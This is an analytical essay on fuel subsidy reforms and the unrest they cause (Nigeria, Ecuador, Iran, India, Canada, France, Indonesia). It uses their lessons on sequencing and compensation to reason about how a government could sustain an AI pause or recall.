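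The much higher failure rates matter because a cap on computing power could also weaken without being repealed. A cap set at a fixed number of chips would lose force as developers learned to do more with each chip, much as a fixed petrol price loses its effect when oil gets more expensive. To keep the cap working, the government would have to tighten it repeatedly, and might face a new fight each time.

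### What makes unrest more likely

Gasim and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changes the odds of unrest when the other factors stay the same. The odds are the chance that unrest happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each extra percentage point on the price of petrol raised the odds by 0.57%, compared with 1.26% for kerosene, which many poor households rely on.

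These effects multiply. Doubling a price adds 100 percentage points, which changes the odds of unrest by a factor of

$$1.0057^{100} \approx 1.8 \text{ for petrol,} \qquad 1.0126^{100} \approx 3.5 \text{ for kerosene.}$$

A reform that would otherwise have a 35% chance of causing unrest would have a 49% chance if it doubled the price of petrol, and a 65% chance if it doubled the price of kerosene. The evidence for the kerosene effect is much stronger. Larger increases in diesel prices were associated with slightly less unrest, perhaps because governments quietly compensate truckers and farmers, as the Dominican government did with its transport unions.

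Each additional percentage point of economic growth cut the odds of unrest by 9% and the odds of a reversal by 6.5%. Each additional point on a four-point scale of civil freedom multiplied the odds of unrest by 2.7 and roughly doubled the odds of a reversal. Both outcomes were less likely in countries with healthier, better educated and richer people.

None of the 43 countries is a rich democracy, so these rates are hard to apply to the United States or Europe. Americans are freer to protest than most people in the sample, but also much better able to absorb a price rise. Kerosene is also a poor comparison for a chatbot, because a family that can't afford kerosene may be unable to cook. People who lose an AI service seem more likely to sue, lobby or vote against the government than to riot, so the figures on reversals are probably a better guide to an AI pause than the figures on unrest.

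In *Lessons from an International Review of Successful and Unsuccessful Consumer Energy Subsidy Reforms*, Gasim, Agnolucci and Ekins (2026) extended the work to 417 attempts. Petrol price rises above 50% appeared to double the rate of failure. The review advises governments to prepare a full plan, pick a good moment, explain the reform, raise prices gradually, compensate people, and eventually let the market set the price. Governments with money, time and public trust can follow this advice more easily, so part of the success of reforms that follow it may come from those advantages instead.

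The 2026 review also found that a failed first attempt makes later reform harder. It suggests that a government facing protests can reverse only part of the price increase. The 2024 study would count that as a failure, although the government might still save most of the money.

Even with all these factors, reversals are hard to predict. At the usual cut-off, the 2024 model identified only 1 of the 48 reversals. At a lower cut-off, it identified two-thirds of them but also wrongly flagged a third of the reforms that lasted. 2035 Initiative's *Political constraints are frustrating fossil fuel tax and subsidy reforms* also found that elections, changes of leader and the quality of the bureaucracy did not explain reforms across 157 countries. A determined leader may not help much either. Martinez-Alvarez and colleagues found that nine presidents and prime ministers who had won the United Nations'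 highest environmental award did no better than others at raising fuel taxes or cutting subsidies.

### From a frozen price to a riot

Freezing fuel prices to prevent unrest can end up causing it. McCulloch, Natalini and colleagues (2022), in *An exploration of the association between fuel subsidies and fuel riots*, found that 41 countries had at least one fuel riot between 2005 and 2018. They counted a violent event as a fuel riot if people's grievances included fuel prices, subsidy cuts or shortages. Such riots were rare, occurring in 59 of 3,011 country-years, or about 2%.

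The events that lead to a riot start when a government fixes the price of fuel. If the world price rises, the government pays the difference, and consumers don't notice. The gap grows until the government can no longer afford it and has to raise the price sharply. McCulloch and colleagues found that countries which left the petrol price unchanged in more than 80% of months moved it by an average of 17.3% when they did change it, compared with 0.7% in the other countries.

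Large price jumps in turn made riots more likely. An extra ten percentage points of price growth in a month raised the odds of a riot by about 23%. Changes in the world price had no clear effect of their own, which fits the idea that people react to what they pay at the pump.

Suppose that petrol costs $1 a litre on the world market and that the cost rises by 1% a month. One government adjusts its price every month, by a cent or two. Another freezes its price at $1. If the second government gives up after $n$ months, it has to raise the price by

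$$1.01^n - 1.$$

If its drivers buy 100 million litres a month, the bill grows like this:

| Length of freeze | World price per litre | Subsidy that month | Price rise needed to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.13 | $13 million | 13% |
| 2 years | $1.27 | $27 million | 27% |
| 3 years | $1.43 | $43 million | 43% |
| 4 years | $1.61 | $61 million | 61% |
| 5 years | $1.82 | $82 million | 82% |

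After three years and five months, the jump passes 50%, the level at which the 2026 review found that failures double. At the end of five years, drivers in both countries pay $1.82, but those in the second country spent those years choosing cars, homes and jobs that make sense only if petrol costs $1. The freeze has made the eventual price rise larger and left people more dependent on the low price.

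McCulloch and colleagues found fewer riots where civil society was freer, though their result is statistically weak. Gasim and colleagues found more unrest after reforms where people had more civil freedom. McCulloch's team counted only violent events, so both findings could be right if people in freer countries protest more often but less violently because they have other ways to be heard.

### Nigeria, 2012 and 2023

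Nigeria has attempted 15 increases in the data of Gasim and colleagues. Thirteen led to unrest, and the government reversed six.

On 1 January 2012, President Goodluck Jonathan's government abruptly ended the petrol subsidy, and the price rose from 65 naira a litre to about 141. Unions called a general strike that shut down much of the economy for a week, and crowds protested in several cities. On 16 January Jonathan cut the price to 97 naira, still 49% above the old price.

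The IMF calls this reform a partial success, since subsidies fell from 4.7% of GDP in 2011 to 3.6% in 2012, but Martinez-Alvarez and colleagues list it among the reversals. The IMF blames poor planning and a government that the public did not trust to spend the savings well.

The increase in 2023 was larger, but the government did not reverse it. President Bola Tinubu announced the end of the subsidy in his inaugural speech on 29 May, and petrol went from under 200 naira to around 500 within days. The unions called a strike, then suspended it after a court order and talks with the government. Over the following months the government promised cash transfers and a temporary wage supplement for its workers, and in 2024 it more than doubled the minimum wage.

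The size of the increase can't explain why Tinubu succeeded where Jonathan had failed, but the politics had changed between their attempts. All three leading candidates in the 2023 election had promised to end the subsidy, so voters who wanted to keep it had no major candidate to vote for. The outgoing government had also budgeted for the subsidy only until June.

The naira then lost more than half its value after the government stopped supporting it, while the pump price stayed at around 617 naira. By 2024 the subsidy had gradually returned, with the state oil company again selling petrol for less than it cost to import. Large price rises that September and October closed the gap.

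Adekaiyaoja, Nwagbo and Thibos write in *Fuel subsidy reform in Nigeria* that the 2023 reform improved the government's finances, but households felt the costs sooner than the benefits. Onukwue (2026) reports in *Fuel subsidy becomes Nigerian election battleground* that Tinubu's main challengers in the January 2027 election now say they would restore the subsidy. The reform outlasted the unions' threats, but more than three years later a new government could still reverse it. An AI pause meant to last for years would also have to survive elections.

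### Ecuador, 2019 and 2025

On 1 October 2019, Ecuador's President Lenín Moreno announced an end to petrol and diesel subsidies, which would have saved about $1.4 billion a year. Petrol prices rose by 25% and diesel prices roughly doubled. Transport workers began the protests, according to IISD, and Indigenous groups from the Amazon and the Andes then took a leading role. The government left the capital, Quito, for a time. After 12 days of violent protests, Moreno cancelled the decree and restored the subsidies. He had promised welfare payments to the poor, but they did not arrive in time to win people over.

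President Daniel Noboa raised petrol prices in 2024, then removed the subsidy on diesel in September 2025. The price of diesel rose 56%, from $1.80 to $2.80 a gallon. CONAIE, the Indigenous confederation that had helped defeat Moreno, called a national strike that lasted a month. Noboa declared emergencies in several provinces, sent in troops and refused to restore the subsidy. CONAIE called off the strike in late October with the new price still in place.

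Transport operators explain at least a large part of the difference between 2019 and 2025. In 2019 they stopped traffic across the country before the Indigenous groups arrived. In 2025 the government offered them payments when it announced the cut, and they largely stayed out of the strike. Noboa also used troops, so it is hard to tell how much the payments achieved on their own.

In an AI pause, the banks, hospitals and software companies that use AI most could have the same role as transport operators in subsidy reforms. A government that secured their cooperation first might withstand the remaining opposition more easily.

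### The oil shock of 2026

Many governments now face this problem at once. The war in Iran pushed oil above $100 a barrel again in September 2026, and people in several countries protested against high fuel prices and blackouts (Kent and Humayun, 2026, *Skyrocketing fuel prices spark protests around the globe*). Protesters burned tyres and cars in Guatemala and Syria, and Indonesian taxi drivers protested against petrol rationing based on number plates (Cave, 2026, *Rising Fuel Prices Set Off Anger and Protests Around the World*).

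Some of these protests were not about subsidy reform. Portuguese drivers were angry about a record diesel price, and residents of the Indonesian city of Makassar faced a fuel shortage. But many governments must choose between passing on the higher cost of fuel and borrowing to pay for more subsidies. Those that hold prices down create a gap between price and cost, which they or their successors may have to close with a sudden price increase.

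### Reforms that never enter the data

Leaders presumably attempt reforms when they expect to succeed. Martinez-Alvarez and colleagues argue that reforms attempted at ordinary times would therefore fail even more often. Many leaders never try. No American president since Bill Clinton, for example, has made a serious effort to raise the federal petrol tax.

The record could be misleading if governments tend to avoid reforms that are likely to fail. Suppose 100 governments consider a reform, and half have a 10% chance of failure while the other half have an 80% chance. If all 50 in the first group go ahead but only 10 in the second, about 13 of the 60 reforms fail, or 22%. If all 100 had tried, 45% would have failed. If an accident forced a government to pause AI, the pause might come at a time the government would never have chosen.

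The bias could also run the other way. A government that puts off reform until it runs out of money has to act during a recession, with a falling currency and little to spend on compensation. If many reforms happened like this, a government that acted early could expect to do better than the average. The finding that reforms go better when the economy is growing is some evidence for this.

Fiscal crises may matter less than this suggests, though. Martinez-Alvarez and colleagues found that crises did not, on average, lead to higher petrol taxes or smaller subsidies. Leaders who governed during crises made more extreme changes, but in both directions, and most crises brought no significant change. It's hard to tell from this which of the two biases is larger.

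Counting from news reports causes other errors. McCulloch and colleagues searched only English-language news, reading the first ten pages of Google results for each set of keywords, and so probably missed riots reported elsewhere. Gasim and colleagues used two more databases and found 142 cases of unrest over 28 years, against McCulloch's 59 country-years of riots over 14 years. That is about five a year against four, a much smaller difference than the totals suggest, though Gasim and colleagues present it as a big improvement in coverage.

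Journalists are also more likely to cover a price rise that ends in a riot than one that everybody accepts. A database built from news reports will therefore miss some quiet successes and make reform look riskier than it is. Price data avoid this problem because they show a 10% jump whether or not anyone wrote about it. Martinez-Alvarez's team used price data and found that governments openly reversed 15% of reforms within five years, close to the 12% that Gasim's team found using news reports. The two samples cover different countries, so the match could be a coincidence, but it gives some reason to trust the figure.

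### Delay without a bill

A government that ignores a growing problem with an AI service could later have to make one large correction instead of several small ones, like a government that freezes the price of petrol. Suppose a welfare agency uses AI to approve claims, and its auditors find the decisions harder to check every year. The agency could have people review a few more cases each year. If it waits five years instead, it may have no trained reviewers left, and a serious error could force it to stop the whole system in a day.

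A similar gap could develop between the price of AI services and what they cost to provide. If a company keeps its monthly fee fixed while customers use more computing power, it will eventually have to raise the fee sharply or limit use. Unlike a country that imports fuel, the company can also close the gap by making its models cheaper to run.

The comparison fails on what delay costs the government. In the petrol example, the frozen price costs the treasury $82 million a month by the end of the fifth year, a bill the finance minister can see. Letting a privately run AI service continue costs the government little, and the service probably brings in tax. The danger from an unsafe model doesn't appear in any budget until something goes wrong. A government can run out of money for petrol subsidies, but it faces no similar pressure to pause AI. An accident might create that pressure, but nobody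 can predict when one will happen.

This could matter most after a failed attempt. Ecuador's subsidies kept costing the government money after Moreno restored them, as Nigeria's did after 2012, and this gave later presidents in both countries a reason to try again. A government that gave up on an AI pause would have no similar expense to give it a reason to retry. If a first failure also makes the next attempt harder, as the 2026 review by Gasim and colleagues found for energy subsidies, many years might pass before anyone tried again.

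## Compensating those who lose

Paying the people a reform hurts can keep the reform from failing. Ending a subsidy frees money for this, because the government no longer spends it on holding the price down.

Suppose five households buy petrol with a subsidy of $0.50 a litre. Together they buy 200 litres a month, so ending the subsidy saves the government $100 a month. The table shows how each household fares if the government then gives all five the same monthly payment.

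| Litres bought | Subsidy lost | Result with $10 each | Result with $20 each | Result with $27 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5 | +$5 | +$15 | +$22 |
| 20 | $10 | $0 | +$10 | +$17 |
| 30 | $15 | −$5 | +$5 | +$12 |
| 50 | $25 | −$15 | −$5 | +$2 |
| 90 | $45 | −$35 | −$25 | −$18 |
| *Cost to the government* | | $50 | $100 | $135 |

A payment of $20 returns exactly what the government saves, and three of the five households gain. A household that buys $x$ litres ends up with

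$$20 - 0.5x = 0.5\,(40 - x)$$

dollars more than before, so it gains if it buys less than the average of 40 litres. The heaviest user pulls that average well above the 30 litres that the middle household buys, which is why most households come out ahead. The table slightly overstates the losses, since people can buy less petrol once the price goes up.

The household that loses $25 may be the hardest to deal with, because it could belong to a bus owner who can block a road, while the household that gains $15 probably has little influence. The government could instead pay each household what it used to receive in subsidy. No household would lose or gain, but the heaviest user would get nine times as much as the lightest.

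A government also has less money for compensation if it uses some of the savings to reduce its deficit. If it keeps half, only one of the five households gains. If it pays $27, four gain, but the reform costs more than it saves. Iran ended up close to the case in the last column.

### Iran's cash payments

Guillaume, Zytek and Farzin (2011) describe Iran as the first major oil exporter to cut its energy subsidies substantially. On 19 December 2010, the government doubled the price of bread and raised energy prices by three to nine times. To compensate households, it paid 455,000 rials a month, then about $45, per household member.

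Iran's government first planned to pay only poorer households. It collected 15 million forms on income and wealth but couldn't reliably tell from them who was poor, so it paid everyone the same. *Iran's subsidy reform from promise to disappointment* (Salehi-Isfahani, 2014) reports that the payments reached about 82% of the population in the first four months and soon reached about 95%, or more than 70 million people.

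Few Iranians trusted the government to keep its word, so before raising prices it deposited two months' payments, about $90 a person, in bank accounts where people could see the money but not withdraw it. On the evening of 18 December, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced on television that prices would rise at midnight and that the accounts would unlock the same day. According to Brookings' *Iran*, the day passed without incident. Two months later, while thousands marched through Tehran in support of the opposition, a smaller crowd gathered a few blocks away to complain that officials had lost their applications for the cash.

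The payments were large for poor families. A family of four received an amount equal to about 60% of the minimum wage. Salehi-Isfahani calculates that the share of Iranians living on less than $5 a day, at international prices, fell from 10.2% in 2009 to 5.1% in 2012, even though sanctions were damaging the economy.

Heavier users did less well. Middle-class families received their first utility bills at the new prices in February, and Brookings expected those bills to wipe out their initial gain. Truckers faced a 22-fold rise in the price of diesel until their protests made the government reduce the increase to ninefold.

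The programme ran into trouble because it paid out more than it raised. ESMAP, an energy programme run by the World Bank, records that the law allowed at most 50% of the new revenue to go to the population and assigned 30% to industry and 20% to the government's own higher costs. In the Iranian year 2012–13, the programme earned 302.8 trillion rials and paid out 413.2 trillion in cash, about 136% of its revenue. The government printed money to cover the gap.

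By 2014 prices overall had risen by 120%, so 455,000 rials bought less than half as much as at the start. The cash programme caused only part of this inflation. A housing scheme financed in the same way cost nearly twice as much as the programme's accumulated deficit, and tighter sanctions helped to bring down the currency. But parliament responded to the inflation by blocking further increases in energy prices, so inflation eroded the price reform too. The higher of Iran's two petrol prices had been about $0.70 a litre just after the reform, close to the world price, but by 2014 petrol sold for about $0.25.

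### India's cooking gas

India took longer, and changed how it paid the subsidy before cutting it. Households used to buy cooking gas cylinders at a low price. From January 2015, they paid the full price nationwide, and the government deposited the subsidy in their bank accounts. Each household received an advance of 568 rupees when it joined, so that it could afford the first cylinder. By mid-2015, about 126 million households had received payments.

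This was the government's second attempt. It had started a similar scheme in 2013 and suspended it in early 2014 after complaints, a few months before an election.

Once the subsidy was a payment to a named person, the government could withdraw it from some people without changing the price for others. The World Bank's *Securing energy subsidy reform* describes a voluntary first step, the "Give it Up" campaign, in which the prime minister and Bollywood stars urged better-off families to give up the subsidy, and a "scroll of honor" listed those who agreed. More than 10 million households did so. In 2016 the government excluded households with a taxable income above 1 million rupees a year.

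The largest cut attracted less attention. When the world price of gas fell in 2020, the payment to most households dropped to zero, and the government didn't restore it when the price recovered. Since 2022 it has paid only the about 100 million poor households in a separate scheme, at first 200 rupees a cylinder and later 300.

The Center for Global Development's *Will Countries Ever Learn How To Do Fuel Subsidy Reform Well?* counts India and Iran among the relative successes. India has kept its payment system and its exclusion of most middle-class households. But the government has at times held down the shop price and reimbursed state oil companies for their losses, so it never fully removed the subsidy.

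### Canada's unnoticed rebate

Equal payments often aren't popular even when most people gain from them. Canada's consumer carbon charge is the best-documented case. Like a subsidy cut, the charge made fuel more expensive and gave the government money to hand back. It began in 2019 at 20 Canadian dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide and reached $80 in 2024. By then, the government was returning 93% of the proceeds to households, in amounts that depended on province and family size but not on fuel use.

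Political scientists surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020. In July 2019, when nearly everyone eligible had just received a first carbon-pricing rebate, only 55% of respondents in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan knew they had received one. Respondents also underestimated the amount, guessing an average of $149 in Ontario, where the true average was $217, and $268 in Saskatchewan, where it was $444. Support for carbon pricing barely moved in Ontario and rose by five percentage points in Saskatchewan, to 32%.

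The rebate was easy to miss because it arrived as a credit on an income tax return. The government later switched to quarterly deposits, but the Globe and Mail's *Carbon pricing needs a makeover* found that seven banks gave the deposit labels such as "EFT Credit Canada", with no mention of its purpose.

Better labels might not have been enough. In one of the surveys, a random half of respondents in Ontario and Saskatchewan saw a mock tax return with their own rebate filled in. They raised their estimates of the rebate but didn't become more supportive of the charge. Instead, they became more likely to think the rebate failed to cover what they paid. This shift was concentrated among Conservative voters, whose party opposed the charge.

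Switzerland returns part of its carbon tax as a discount on health insurance, but after more than ten years, 85% of people didn't know about the discount. Telling people about it increased support for the existing tax by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but didn't increase support for a higher tax.

It's also disputed whether most Canadians gained. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *A Distributional Analysis of the Federal Fuel Charge* (2024) projected that in 2030–31 the average household in every affected province would get back more than it paid, but would lose overall once the lower wages and investment income caused by the charge were included. According to Shiell's *What Will We Gain from Axing the Tax?* (2025), the budget officer's estimates show at least 80% of households gaining on cash alone and 40% gaining with the economic effects included. Shiell's own estimates are more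 favourable, with at least half of households gaining in four of the eight provinces in 2024–25. None of these figures includes the benefit of lower emissions.

Public beliefs were more pessimistic than any of these estimates. In a January 2024 poll that Shiell cites, 24% of respondents believed that most people got back at least as much as they paid. Of those with an opinion, 68% thought they would save money if the charge ended.

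Canada exempted heating oil from its consumer carbon charge in November 2023. In March 2025, shortly before an election, Mark Carney ended the charge in his first act as prime minister. The Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025) set out a final rebate in April, worth $302 for a family of four in Ontario and $456 in Alberta. The government kept the carbon price on large industrial emitters, a charge consumers don't see at the pump.

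Ending the charge took a regular rebate away from millions of people. The C.D. Howe Institute's *From Rebate to Rate Cut* finds that low-income households lost out when an income tax cut replaced the rebate. Pierson's account of how social programmes gain defenders predicts that recipients would have fought to keep it, but people are unlikely to defend a benefit they don't know they have.

### Expecting to lose

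French voters were even more pessimistic. The government had raised its carbon tax from €7 a tonne in 2014 to €44.60 in 2018, and planned to reach €86.20 by 2022. It dropped the plan in late 2018 after the yellow vest protests, which began over fuel prices.

A few months later, Douenne and Fabre surveyed more than 3,000 French people for *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022). They asked about a new tax that would add €0.11 to the price of a litre of petrol, with €110 a year paid to every adult. Using data on household budgets, they estimated that 70% of households would gain. Only 14% of respondents thought their own household would, and 10% approved of the policy.

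To test whether these beliefs caused the opposition, the researchers also offered versions that paid only the poorest 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of people. Someone around the 35th percentile of income might be randomly shown the 40% version and qualify, or the 30% version and get nothing. Any difference in support between these two groups should therefore come from whether they expected to receive the payment.

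Eligibility alone made only a modest difference. Among those who qualified for the version aimed at the poorest 20%, 43% accepted it, compared with 36% of those who didn't qualify. But many people who qualified still expected to lose. Suppose that, in every 100 people, eligibility leads 14 more to believe they will gain and 7 more to accept the tax. Then about half of those who were persuaded they would gain also came to accept the tax. By this kind of reasoning, Douenne and Fabre estimate that convincing someone they would gain raises the chance that they accept the tax by 50 percentage points.

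Convincing them is the hard part. When respondents were told whether they would probably gain or lose, they tended to believe bad news and dismiss good news, especially if they already opposed the tax. The survey's timing probably made the results worse than usual, since about half of respondents in other French polls before and after the protests accepted an unspecified increase.

Receiving the money may persuade people better than a survey can. In 2011 El Salvador replaced a gas subsidy with payments that left all but the richest 20% of households better off. The World Bank reports that 70% of Salvadorans nevertheless disapproved. *When Winners Feel Like Losers* (2015), by Oscar Calvo-Gonzalez, Barbara Cunha and Riccardo Trezzi, found that opinion improved considerably over the next two and a half years, as households received the payments. Canada's experience suggests that payments improve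 opinion only if people can tell what the money is.

### Spanish coal miners

Spain's Socialist government gained votes in the areas where it closed coal mines. In October 2018 it agreed with unions and mining companies to close 28 mines by the end of 2019, eliminating 1,677 jobs. Miners over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. Younger miners received €10,000 plus 35 days' pay for every year they had worked, and could retrain. The government promised the mining districts €250 million in support and investment between 2019 and 2027.

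An election followed in April 2019. Political scientists compared 108 mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces and found that the Socialist vote had risen by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities since earlier elections. The effect is small, but studies of other local job losses generally find that the governing party loses votes.

Payments to individual miners don't seem to explain the Socialists' gains, which were no larger where miners made up more of the population. The party did gain more in Asturias, the most heavily unionised of the three provinces. The unions had negotiated the deal and held local meetings to explain it, so people heard about the compensation from an organisation they trusted. But Asturias differs from the other two provinces in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

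The government could also negotiate more easily with the coal companies and unions because their industry was already disappearing. Spanish coal needed state aid, and European rules required uncompetitive mines that received it to close by the end of 2018.

### Paying now for a promise

People who lose from a reform usually bear the loss at once, but a later government could cut the money promised in return. In the example of the five households, if people think there is only a 50% chance that the $20 will arrive, they will value the promise at about $10. The number who expect to gain then drops from three to one, although the policy is the same. Nigeria's government had this problem in 2012.

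Iran and India both avoided this problem by paying people before the price went up. Spanish voters rewarded the government even though most of the €250 million was still years away. They had a signed agreement, which the government had put into law three months before the vote, and unions that would notice if the money didn't come.

Iran's later reforms show how quickly this trust can disappear. In November 2019 the government raised the petrol price without warning, by 50% according to DW. It promised to pass the proceeds on to households, but this time it hadn't deposited the money in their accounts beforehand. Mass protests followed, and security forces killed hundreds of people. Sanctions had made Iranians much poorer by then, so the missing deposit doesn't fully explain the protests.

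In early 2026 Iran did offer money up front as it was ending cheap foreign currency for importers. NIAC's *Iran Moves to End Preferential Exchange Rates Amid Inflation* describes a monthly credit of 1 million tomans per person for basic goods, with four months' worth to be paid at the start. Arab News' *Iranians to receive monthly payment amid economic woes, protests* puts the credit at about $7 a month. A family of four would get roughly 28% of the minimum wage, less than half the share families received in 2011. The offer came after a week of protests, and Annahar's *Iran announces $7 monthly payment amid protests over economic crisis* reports that many Iranians saw it as an insult or a "bribe". Inflation had already shrunk earlier payments. Iran International calculated in April 2025 that the monthly cash payments dating from a 2022 reform were worth between $3.74 and $5.

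A government can protect a payment from inflation by linking it to prices, but then it needs revenue that rises with them. Iran would have had to keep raising energy prices, which parliament refused to do. Salehi-Isfahani concludes that cash transfers should pay for themselves and not draw on the general budget.

### A pause frees no public money

That condition is hard to meet with AI. Suppose the five households lose an AI service instead of a petrol subsidy, with the same losses of $5 to $45. Paying each household $20 would again cost $100, but the government has saved nothing. If it raises the $100 by taxing the five equally, each pays $20, gets $20 back, and still has its original loss.

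The government could fund compensation by borrowing or by taxing someone else. Taxing AI companies, the obvious candidates, would be harder during a service withdrawal because their revenue would fall just as compensation came due. A training pause would require far less compensation. It would also be easier to finance, because companies would save what they now spend on training and the government could tax part of those savings.

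A cap on computing power could pay for itself if the government auctioned permits for a limited number of chips. AI services would become more expensive, as fuel did under the carbon charge, but the government could return the proceeds to the public. It would need to make sure people noticed these payments.

The surveys by Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a rough idea of the cost of compensating users in cash. Paying all 115 million American users the median sum of $11 a month would cost about $15 billion a year, and half of them would still feel worse off. Satisfying the 12% who refused $500 a month, who are comparable to the 90-litre household, would cost more than $80 billion a year, even if the government could identify them. Compensating firms would add to these costs.

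### When cash can't replace the service

The household that buys 30 litres of petrol can spend $15 of its $20 on the higher price, drive as much as before and keep $5. A clinic that loses its only AI transcription service can't spend its compensation on the same service, because nobody is selling it. It has to spend the money on a replacement, such as typists.

If many clinics lose the service at once, there may not be enough typists. Suppose 1,000 clinics each receive $50,000 to hire a typist, and only 200 typists are looking for work. The clinics will bid up typists' pay, and at least 800 clinics will still have no typist. More cash would raise wages further, but the number of typists wouldn't grow until people had time to train.

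The best compensation for losing an AI service is usually another service that does the same job. Money is more useful for what the substitute doesn't cover, such as the cost of switching.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| An older model kept running | The developer, or the government under a contract | Users whose work needs the newer model |
| Usage credits for another model | Usually the developer | Free users, and anyone who can't easily switch |
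| A transition fund for firms | Taxpayers, or AI companies through a levy | Households, and workers whom AI has already replaced |
| Liability on the developer | The developer, its insurers and its shareholders | Users whose contracts rule out claims, and everyone if the developer goes bankrupt |

An older model is the closest substitute for a recalled one, and many users might hardly notice the change. But somebody has to keep chips available to run it, which costs money even before a recall. The substitution also works only if the older model is safe. If it shares the fault that led to the recall, the government would have to withdraw both.

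Usage credits, which customers also received after the Fable 5 shutdown, are cheap for the developer. A $100 credit costs it only what it spends on serving the customer, which may be far less, and the customer stays. Credits based on past spending give the most to the heaviest users, which is the opposite of what Iran did. That may be good politics, since those users have the most to lose, but someone who relied on the free version would get nothing. Credits also don't pay for the weeks an engineer spends rebuilding and testing a product on a different model, and they would be worthless in a full service withdrawal.

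A transition fund could pay for that engineer, or for staff to do the work by hand. The Spanish deal is the natural model, but it covered 1,677 miners who worked in known places and had unions to bargain for them. Firms that depend on AI are spread across the economy, and a growing industry has less reason to accept terms than a shrinking one. A government might do better to negotiate with bodies that already speak for users, such as hospital associations, and let them explain the result to their members.

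Such a fund could also encourage the dependence it is meant to relieve. Suppose a firm can keep a manual fallback for $10,000 a year. Without one, it faces a 5% chance each year of a withdrawal that would cost it $300,000. The expected loss is $15,000 a year, so the fallback is worth keeping. If the firm expects the fund to cover half its losses, its own expected loss falls to $7,500, which is less than the fallback costs, so it does better to drop the fallback. Equal payments to every firm of a similar size would avoid this, because a firm that had kept its fallback would receive as much as one that hadn't. But as with the five households, the most dependent firms would get less than they lost.

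Making the developer liable puts the cost on the company that chose to release the model, and gives it a reason to test more carefully beforehand. But it also gives the company a reason to hide a fault or fight a recall, since admitting the fault would expose it to claims. Customers can also lose more than the company is worth. If a recall costs them $5 billion and the developer has $1 billion, they will recover at most 20% of their losses, probably after years in court. When a government recalls a model as a precaution and nobody has proved it unsafe, the developer will argue that the government should pay instead.

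Foreign users would probably be left out of all but the first two schemes. If the United States ordered a recall, a clinic in Nairobi could lose the same service as one in Chicago, but Congress would be unlikely to pay for typists in Nairobi. Kenyans can't vote in American elections, so the Nairobi clinic's loss would add to the political cost only if the Kenyan government took up the complaint.

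## The order, pace and timing of withdrawal

Compensation seems to work better when people receive it before the loss, as Iran's experience in 2010 and 2019 suggests. Sequencing a reform means choosing this order, as well as the pace (one step or several) and the timing (when to start). A government can get one of these right and another wrong. It might pay people first but then double the price overnight, or raise the price slowly but start a month before an election.

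### How much the design matters to the public

Hoy, Kim and colleagues measured how such choices affect opinion in *Public Preferences for Economic Reforms Are Shaped More by Design Than Cost* (2025), a World Bank study published by the Melbourne Institute. They used ten phone surveys of about 10,000 people in Egypt, Indonesia, Mongolia, Nigeria and Uzbekistan. Outside Nigeria, each person heard about a petrol or electricity price rise of random size, then judged several versions of it, such as an immediate rise, one spread over three years, and an immediate rise with compensation. A random part of the sample first heard a reason for the reform, for example that cheap petrol mostly benefits richer households.

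About 70% strongly opposed an immediate doubling of the price. The table shows how far strong opposition fell when the reform changed.

| Change to the reform | Fall in strong opposition (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Compensation for households hit hard | 27 |
| Higher price for heavy users only | 26 |
| Same rise spread over three years | 23 |
| Immediate rise of 10% instead of 100% | 19 |
| Immediate rise of 50% instead of 100% | 12 |
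| An explanation beforehand | about 9 |

People objected less to a doubling of the price over three years than to an immediate 10% rise. The doubling would also raise ten times as much money, if people bought the same amount. Hoy and colleagues conclude that a government could spend up to 90% of the proceeds on compensation and still keep at least as much as it would from the 10% rise.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of the design features. Each respondent judged only one price rise but more than one design, and someone who hears both a harsh version and a gentle one is likely to favour the gentle one by contrast. Hoy and colleagues attribute the result for heavy users to a sense of fairness, but a simpler explanation is that most respondents in Egypt and Indonesia would not have had to pay. In those countries this version raised the petrol price only for cars, and by the study's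 figures about 9% of Egyptian households and 13% of Indonesian ones have a private vehicle.

The surveys also measured opinion when people first heard of a reform. A government that spreads a price rise over three years still has to keep the policy in place through the third year, and it has to deal with unions and companies as well as the public.

Before the results came out, 66 experts predicted them. They overestimated how much the size of the price rise would matter and underestimated how much the design would. About half thought people would most want cash payments for everyone, but fewer than 10% of respondents chose that, and around 40% preferred better public services and infrastructure.

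### Indonesia since 1998

Indonesia has raised fuel prices so often that researchers can compare its attempts. In early 1998 President Suharto agreed to cut subsidies in return for an IMF loan, after the rupiah had fallen from 2,500 to nearly 10,000 per dollar in six months. The IMF's plan spread the cuts over 1998 and 1999, but Suharto's government made large cuts in May 1998, before the meeting on the first loan payment, and did little to protect the poor. Students occupied parliament, riots broke out in several cities, and Suharto resigned that month.

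| Date | Price rise | Help for households | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Petrol 71%, diesel 60%, kerosene 25% | Very little | Riots; Suharto resigned |
| 2000–2003 | Several | Promised, but much of it never came | Violent demonstrations |
| 2005 | 29% in March, 114% in October | Cash for about a third of households | No major backlash |
| 2008 | Petrol 33%, diesel 28% | Cash again | Government cut prices again within months |
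| 2013 | About 40% | Cash for 15.5 million households | Price held |
| 2014–15 | Petrol 31%, diesel 36% | Cash for about 15 million households | Petrol subsidy left the budget, then partly returned |

*The Domestic Politics of Fossil Fuel Subsidies and Their Reform* (Skovgaard and van Asselt, 2018) treats social assistance as a necessary condition for the later successes. The contrast between 1998 and 2005 supports this view, since the fuel price increase of October 2005 was larger than any in 1998. But much else had changed. The economy shrank by 13.5% in 1998, and many Indonesians already wanted to be rid of Suharto and the corruption around him. By October 2005 they had an elected president who had been in office for a year. The cash assistance probably helped, but this comparison can't show how much.

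Indonesia also got better at paying people. Inchauste and Victor describe a virtuous circle in which the savings from one price rise help fund the registers and payment systems that make the next one easier. An AI pause would not start such a circle because it frees no public money.

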